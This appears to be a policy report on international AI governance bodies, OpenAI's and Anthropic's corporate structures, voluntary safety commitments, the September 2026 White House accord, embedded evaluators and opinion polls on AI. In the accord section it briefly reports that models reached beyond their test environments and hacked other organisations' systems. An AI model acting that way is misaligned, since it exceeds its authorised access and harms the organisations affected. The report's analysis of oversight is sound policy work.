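In May 2026 the G7 updated this framework to draw on more sources of data, and its supporters are encouraging developers to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents. Shared categories help readers compare developers' reports. Without them, if one developer reports every hacked account and another reports only attacks that cause injuries, a reader who compares their totals will think the more candid company is the more dangerous one. California and New York have coordinated their own definitions of an AI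 incident for similar reasons.

G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in the final texts of their June summit in Évian, France. They adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed incident sharing and supply chains with the heads of several AI companies. They also supported making national rules more compatible. Companies want this too, because it would lower the cost of selling across borders. It would also lower prices for customers if competition made companies pass on the saving.

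The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members sign a non-binding declaration on cooperation over the supply of chips, rare earths and AI. At a second summit in June 2026, ten more members joined, including Germany, Kazakhstan, Panama, the Netherlands and the EU, bringing the total to 24. The Netherlands is an especially valuable partner because ASML is based there.

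Members get a place in American supply-chain talks and perhaps some funding. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. One aim is to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by letting customs officers check where goods come from, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The three projects would cost at most $150 million, which is about what private investors spent on AI infrastructure every three hours in 2025, going by Guterres's figure.

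Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica has to offer, since it has no public plan, although it will probably receive more money. Its purpose is also easy to misread, because officials often call a secure supply of chips and minerals "economic security". A country can have plenty of both while its office workers lose their jobs.

### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

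On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web reported that month. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

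The promise to share warnings is useful even with few signatories. If Anthropic discovered that criminals were using its model to break into banks, it could alert Canada and Microsoft at little disadvantage to itself, and both could act whether or not Google had signed. Outside testing is harder to sustain because the delay gives rivals that haven't signed a head start. The words "where appropriate" let a signatory decide that a particular test isn't worth that delay.

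Two weeks later at Bridgetown, Macron proposed making acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access, so a developer that refused would lose customers in Europe. But a company could accept the principles without changing its practices until governments replaced "where appropriate" with a rule that officials could apply, such as a list of tests for every model above a certain capability.

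Neither Guterres's framework nor Mottley's kill switch would give a small country an alternative supplier. If Barbados cut off a dangerous model that its hospitals used for scheduling and records, it would stop the danger but leave the hospitals without a replacement.

Shared computing power in the region could fill this gap. Suppose a modest data centre, able to run downloadable models for public services, cost $60 million a year. Running one alone would cost Barbados, with about 280,000 people, more than $200 per person. Shared among the roughly 18 million people of the Caribbean Community, a group of 15 states and territories, it would cost a little over $3 each. The members would have to agree on where to put it and who gets priority in an emergency. They might also need a second site in case a hurricane knocked out the first. Guterres did not include shared computing in his list for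 the framework, but the fund he separately proposed to build AI capacity could pay for it if governments contribute.

### Which bodies can inspect, penalise or redistribute

| Body | Inspect developers | Penalise breaches | Redistribute money or access | Jobs and incomes in its mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | Yes, as a subject to study |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No; governments can ask for funds | Indirectly, under AI's "implications" |
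| WAICO | No | No | Possibly, through training and shared technology | Not by name |
| Council of Europe convention | No; governments report on themselves | No | No | No, though it may protect people who rely on benefits |
| G7 reporting framework | No; companies report on themselves | No | No | No |
| Pax Silica | No | No | Small grants | No; it deals with supply chains |
| Paris Call | Outside tests "where appropriate" | No | No | Not among its main promises |

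The table shows that the AI bodies have no powers to impose penalties and almost none to inspect. The IAEA, the OPCW and the Cambodian garment programme all had the right to enter premises, but they still struggled when governments would not act on their findings. The AI bodies do not yet have enough inspection power to face that problem.

Redistribution has made slightly more progress than inspection, because training and access to models are cheap for countries and companies to provide and can be good for business. Replacing a displaced worker's income is expensive and wins no customers, and none of the seven bodies is tasked with it. The ILO's convention on platform work is still the only recent global treaty that deals directly with how software affects people's pay.

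### The limits set by national power

The United States opposes global regulation of its frontier developers. A White House adviser represented it at the Geneva Dialogue and emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before release. The order rules out compulsory licences and approvals. The White House accord of September is also voluntary.

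Under the June order, officials decide through a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes sense if the reasons include a model's ability to break into military networks, but other countries then have to trust the American judgement without seeing how officials reached it. After the 737 MAX crashes, European regulators could study the aircraft and carry out their own review, whereas foreign regulators have no similar right to examine an unreleased American model.

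In the same month, the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, including Fable 5. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued in July that this embargo damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Many Pax Silica signatories, which had just sided with Washington on chips and minerals, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Their membership had not protected them from the restriction.

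Suppose a bank in Panama had replaced 50 clerks with an agent that ran on such a model. If access ended overnight, the bank would have neither, and hiring and training new clerks might take months. The restriction would add to the economic harm from the original layoffs. No international body could have reviewed the American decision or compensated the bank. A global agreement could require suppliers to give notice before cutting off essential services, with exceptions for real emergencies, but no existing body has proposed such a rule for AI.

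The June restriction is also evidence that governments can control frontier developers. The US government decided who could use some of the world's most capable models, without a new treaty or inspectorate. It could use similar powers against a developer that broke an international safety rule, if it ever accepted one. But governments have not agreed on such a rule, and there is no assurance that the United States would apply it to its own companies when doing so cost them money.

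China has not accepted outside control over its developers either, although its policies overlap with Western ones more than the rival summits suggest. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese AI law uses risk categories that also appear in the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems. The experts in their discussion disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AI that matches people at most tasks. Some thought that recent American models and policies had already begun to change minds in Beijing.

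The same experts expected little from the UN unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving downloadable models and reporting on risks to the financial system. Both would be reasonable places to start. A model that anyone can download can cause harm in either country, whoever published it, and a failure at a large bank can spread through payments and loans to the other country's banks. Either government could send a warning without revealing how its best models work.

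Other governments are acting before the United States and China reach agreement. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, signed the WAICO treaty three weeks later, and offered to host WAICO's Central Asia office. Some companies in other countries already combine American and Chinese models, or switch to Chinese ones where American models are too expensive or hard to get.

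## The record of AI companies under commercial pressure

Since no international body can inspect or penalise frontier developers, the public relies heavily on what the companies do voluntarily. Some have let outsiders test their models and given directors the right to put safety ahead of profit. But they still decide for themselves how fast to move, and several of their promises now depend on what rivals do.

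### What the corporate structures allow

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how they differ from ordinary corporations. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they distrusted him. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed factors other than the price.

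Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, without specifying their relative weights. Only shareholders can sue over this balance, so a clerk who lost a job to an AI model would need some other ground for a lawsuit. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares.

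#### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a commercial arm that capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their money. If an early investor's $10 million stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap resembled a windfall clause, except that it limited investors' returns instead of taxing the company's profit.

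In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, so the same investor would now keep all $3 billion. Microsoft received 27 percent of the company, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful. It probably does worse if OpenAI takes over much of the economy, because the cap would have mattered most in that case.

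Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before letting OpenAI's restructuring go ahead. In the group's view, the most important is that directors making safety and security decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose.

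Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's foundation keeps control of the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation can appoint and remove directors, and that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But the committee is not required to use that power. Normally, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

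The foundation also has money at stake. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose $13 billion at the 2025 valuation. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the nonprofit-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. The Delaware Attorney General partly addressed this by requiring at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, to stay off the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

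OpenAI's board has used its strongest power, firing the chief executive, once. It fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. The episode still suggests that directors may struggle to enforce an unpopular decision when staff and investors can threaten to leave.

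OpenAI's new structure matters most when its mission and commercial success diverge, but the company's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the two as advancing "together" under that structure.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic gives investors less power. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the company's five classes of stock was for sale. People who bought it in November cannot outvote the founders, even by voting together.

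One use of this power, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is to make sure that managers have reasons to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. However, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders helped select the first trustees, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

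*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the share sale, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The agreement that governs the trust was not public.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation | The trust chooses four; the founders' votes decide three |
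| How directors must weigh safety | By the mission alone | In balance with shareholders' and other people's interests |
| Who can halt a release | The foundation's safety committee, explicitly | The prospectus does not clearly assign the decision |
| Duty to people who lose work | None specific | None specific |

The last row shows the main gap for economic security. OpenAI's mission-only rule covers safety and security, so it would not normally apply to a decision to market an agent as a replacement for clerks. Anthropic's directors must consider the people the company affects. They could count displaced workers among those people, but could also decide that cheaper services for everyone else outweigh the harm to those workers.

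### What investors and suppliers expect

Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 19 November 2026 for about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). Some buyers were also suppliers. Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and has offered it financing, bought about $1 billion of stock, and Google bought about $10 billion. Such shareholders can profit when Anthropic rents more computing power, even if its share price does not rise.

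Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Five percent of the stock would be worth $75 billion, or about $9 for each person on Earth, at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale. That is far more than Nvidia would owe in a year under the windfall clause, and the pledge does not depend on Anthropic making a profit. How the fund spends the money will determine whether any of it reaches people who lose work to AI.

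The larger pressure comes from spending companies have already promised. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Several of these companies rent computing power to frontier developers, so they need the developers to keep growing.

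The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That $30 billion would cover about eight months of losses at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's position is stronger. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. But he estimates its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at that pace. The company can meet these commitments only if it grows or raises more money.

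When a developer has large fixed commitments, delaying a model can cause a loss instead of a smaller profit. Suppose a developer earns $70 billion a year, owes $80 billion a year for computing, and expects its next model to double its revenue. If it releases the model on time, it has $60 billion left after paying for computing. If it delays for a year and revenue stays flat, it is $10 billion short before paying any staff. With a computing bill of only $40 billion, the same delay would still leave it $30 billion.

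During a slowdown, a developer could still use that computing power to serve customers, run safety research or sublet it to others. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, enough to cover the $10 billion gap in this example for 13 years. Commitments make restraint more expensive, but at least Anthropic could afford a good deal of it.

### Promises on paper

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric. Companies averaged a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and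 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero. Secrecy is more reasonable for security than for most subjects, since published details can help a thief. But outsiders get little protection from a promise they cannot check, even if the company keeps it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the 12 on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would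 have scored 52 percent, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall without inventing anything new. Most companies had not specified the level of capability at which they would pause development.

A company can also have a framework that scores well and fail to use it, which is easiest to see when it releases a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety document until several weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. It had described the first release as experimental, but customers were already using the model.

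In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in 2024 that it never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

#### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates steps Anthropic will take by itself from steps it thinks the whole industry should take, and adds regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

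OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised framework lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These clauses make the competitive pressure explicit, but they tie every company's standards to those of the least careful one. If a rival's protections are at level 4 and OpenAI's are at level 8, OpenAI could drop to level 5 and still comply with the last condition. The requirement to announce the change therefore matters because it warns governments that standards are falling.

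### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the newest set of promises. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. It has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

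1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer is a response to real incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

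The accord carries no legal penalty, and in the earlier game between two companies, an inspector who never imposes a fine does not change the outcome. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they can see only what becomes public, such as a hacked customer, and would rarely know that a competitor had skipped a test.

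Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already done or promised some of what the accord calls for. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees on their boards. The accord may matter more at Meta and SpaceX, though a board committee has limited independence where one shareholder has enough votes to replace the directors.

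A White House task force started work in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
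| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is no deadline for completing an audit, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

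Some auditors want tighter rules. Avani Desai, head of the audit firm Schellman, asks in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) who will audit the AI auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both would gain business from strict requirements, but their concern is sound. If one firm offers a six-month audit for $5 million and another offers a two-week review for $200,000, the accord gives a developer no evident reason to choose the first.

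### Lobbying, donations and calls for a slowdown

Altman, Amodei and more than a thousand AI company employees have asked for ways to slow frontier development. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of a slowdown, called the White House accord only "a start".

Some political spending by the same people and companies has pointed the other way. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is about 14 times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024. Brockman also backed Leading the Future, a campaign group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes many state AI laws. These were personal donations, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's policy, but Brockman signed the accord on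 the company's behalf.

OpenAI's record is mixed, since it lobbied against California's SB 1047 but later endorsed other safety bills in the state. Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be softened, then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which relies more on disclosure. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

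Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public position, since a company that wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone would lobby for rules that bind every competitor. A company that expected to comply more cheaply than its rivals would do the same. The two explanations could be distinguished by how Anthropic responds to rules that would cost it more than others, such as a tax on model usage or a limit on how much computing power the leading company may add.

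### Does stopping alone only help careless rivals?

Developers usually defend their speed by saying that if they slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposal only if the industry does. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it could lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research.

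In Gan's model, rivals partly match one developer's slowdown, which partly supports this defence but means the effort is not wasted. The defence also assumes that the company making it is more careful than its rivals, and although every developer can claim this, they can't all be right.

The argument that competition prevents restraint is weakest where restraint would reduce a developer's lead little or not at all. A developer that is three months ahead could use two of them for extra testing and still release first. Publishing test results, reporting incidents and giving statisticians data on how customers use AI would hardly slow training. Helping displaced workers would hardly slow it either. One percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace is about $670 million a year, or half a percent of the cash it had before its share sale.

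Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a partial test of how AI companies act under commercial pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is still fighting that designation in court.

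OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, as the companies' defence would predict. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, and it then sold shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Evidently, a developer can refuse a powerful customer on its own and survive. But refusing one customer costs much less than withholding a new model from all of them, and no leading developer has withheld one for long enough to show what rivals would do.

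### What outside assessors may see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

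OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

Assessing companies from the inside is much better than judging them by what they choose to disclose. An assessor who can read internal messages and watch a test might notice that staff had ignored a warning, which someone scoring the company from public documents would miss. But METR, unlike a bank examiner, does not work for a regulator that can restrict a company's business. It can only publish what it finds and hope that directors, customers or officials respond.

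Redactions and delays could also weaken a report without changing its conclusions. If an assessor found that safeguards failed in 30 of 1,000 attempts, a company might have a good reason to hide the method of attack, but readers would still need the failure rate. A two-month delay would matter little if the model stayed on sale for a year, but a great deal if the company replaced it within those two months. An international body could set rules for redactions and delays. For example, it could let a company withhold technical details from the public as long as an official from another country could read the full report.

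### What the records reveal about motive

Anthropic's prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors could sue over ones they left out, so the warning is poor evidence of either unusual candour, as supporters may see it, or a boast about how powerful the product is, as sceptics may.

Nolan also reports that, according to the filing, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's shareholders could lose no more than their investment, so victims and governments would bear the rest. The company has described an externality of its own business that exists whatever its founders intend.

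Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than its warnings are. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms put business at risk, and a purely profit-seeking company would probably have found a compromise. But the refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win other customers. The founders' special share is harder to interpret because it protects the founders' jobs as well as shielding the company's mission from impatient investors.

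OpenAI's postponed share sale is similarly ambiguous. Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was losing more than it earned, so it might also have had financial reasons to wait, and it kept seeking private money.

A conditional promise would be easier to judge. A developer could publicly commit to delaying the release of its next model by three months, with outside verification, once its two closest rivals signed the same commitment. The developer would lose nothing if they refused, so fear of falling behind would no longer be a reason not to sign. The White House accord brought together most of the companies needed for such a promise but does not include one.

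## Surveys and consultations

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most would accept safety rules that slow it down. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research group, 64 percent of adults said AI development in the United States was moving "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely to say "too fast" (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent). The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

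In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. These results are encouraging for the common speed limit that Gan modelled, but people who want companies to slow down may want Congress, rather than an international body, to make them do it.

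### How wording changes the answers

Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the 1,202 people surveyed, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) each report a poll that asked about the end of humanity in different words.

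| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" and still call extinction unlikely, so the first and last rows don't conflict. The second row is harder to explain, because AI is a technology. Some people may be more worried when a pollster names AI, or less worried when "could potentially threaten" becomes "will cause". The samples also differ, since YouGov interviews people who signed up for its panel and Jain's poll covered only registered voters.

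The 73 percent figure is therefore good evidence of widespread unease, but it does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents harming humanity on their own.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys for Our World in Data. Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos each questioned a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults in 2026. Roser left out polls of volunteers, which can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 percent did.

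More people were negative than positive about AI in every survey, but the size of the positive group depended on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. It found that 9 percent were more excited than concerned, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 37 percent chose the middle option, feeling both equally. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent said more good while 55 percent said more harm.

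The share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly seems to depend less on which answers a survey offers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that let people say they were not sure. In it, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the speed was about right, 2 percent said too slowly, and 16 percent were not sure. The "too fast" share was almost the same in the AP-NORC poll, although the two surveys were seven months apart.

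Many people answer these questions with little experience of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 23 percent of people who don't use AI were not sure what they thought of it and 35 percent were very negative, compared with 5 percent and 16 percent of heavy users. But even among heavy users, 34 percent were negative and 23 percent positive, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the negative views.

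### Jobs and the sharing of profits

In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Most designs for a global AI body cover only human control. The workforce question was about American workers, so the poll doesn't show whether respondents would pay to help workers in other countries.

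These worries are mostly about the future, since economists have not yet measured widespread job losses. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly 8 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and 6 percent expected it to add some. Far fewer people fear for their own work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41 percent of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

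Many Americans also doubt they will share in the gains. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a YouGov poll in which respondents expected high earners and technology companies to benefit and low-paid workers to be at risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

People with these views might support an AI tax or a public share of AI profits, but none of these results measures that. Someone who expects the rich to gain most could prefer cheaper AI, help for the unemployed or a ban on certain products. Support would also depend on the wording of the question. A pollster could describe Senator Sanders's bill as taking half the shares of every large AI company or, by his estimate, as paying each American about $1,045 a year. The second description would probably draw more support.

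### Costs and competition with China

Support for safety rules stays high when the question mentions slower development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent wanted independent safety standards to be compulsory for companies, at the cost of slower progress if necessary, and 9 percent did not. Asked to choose, 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14 percent put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

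The two questions also concern different policies, so the difference between 91 and 86 percent doesn't measure the effect of mentioning a drawback. Slower development is also an unusual drawback, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. A question that mentioned higher prices for AI services, smaller pension fund returns or a Chinese lead in military AI would be a harder test of public support.

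President Trump argues against a slowdown mainly by pointing to China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government's AI policy to focus on competing with China, far fewer than said the same about human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call both important. Labow adds that Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about competing with other countries than about human control or protecting workers. An agreement that seemed to help China might therefore lose support mainly in one party.

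A survey experiment could measure this directly. A pollster would randomly split a sample in two and ask both halves whether they support an international body that can inspect AI companies. Only the second half would first read that China might cheat. Any difference larger than chance would then come from that sentence. With $n$ people in each half, and support of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the margin of error on the difference is about

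$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With groups of 1,000, a fall in support from 86 to 80 percent would exceed the margin of error of about 3.3 points, but a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. The pollster could give other groups a sentence about prices or jobs, and could name the United Nations, the United States or China as the body's host.

### Opinion outside the United States

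Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited or nervous. Across all the countries, the two feelings were almost equally common, and often the same people had both. Excitement was more common in much of Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America.

A Gallup survey of 37 countries found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), covering 25 countries, found more concern than excitement. Differences in the countries, dates and questions could all contribute to the contrasting results. For example, someone can have positive feelings about a translation app and still be more concerned than excited about AI in general.

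Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who said that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But both countries remained less positive than parts of Asia and Latin America.

In the Ipsos survey, 70 percent of workers in high-income households said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54 percent in low-income households. Ipsos interviews people mainly online, so it largely misses the quarter of the world's population that has no internet access. Its results for poorer countries probably reflect the views of city dwellers with office jobs better than those of farmers.

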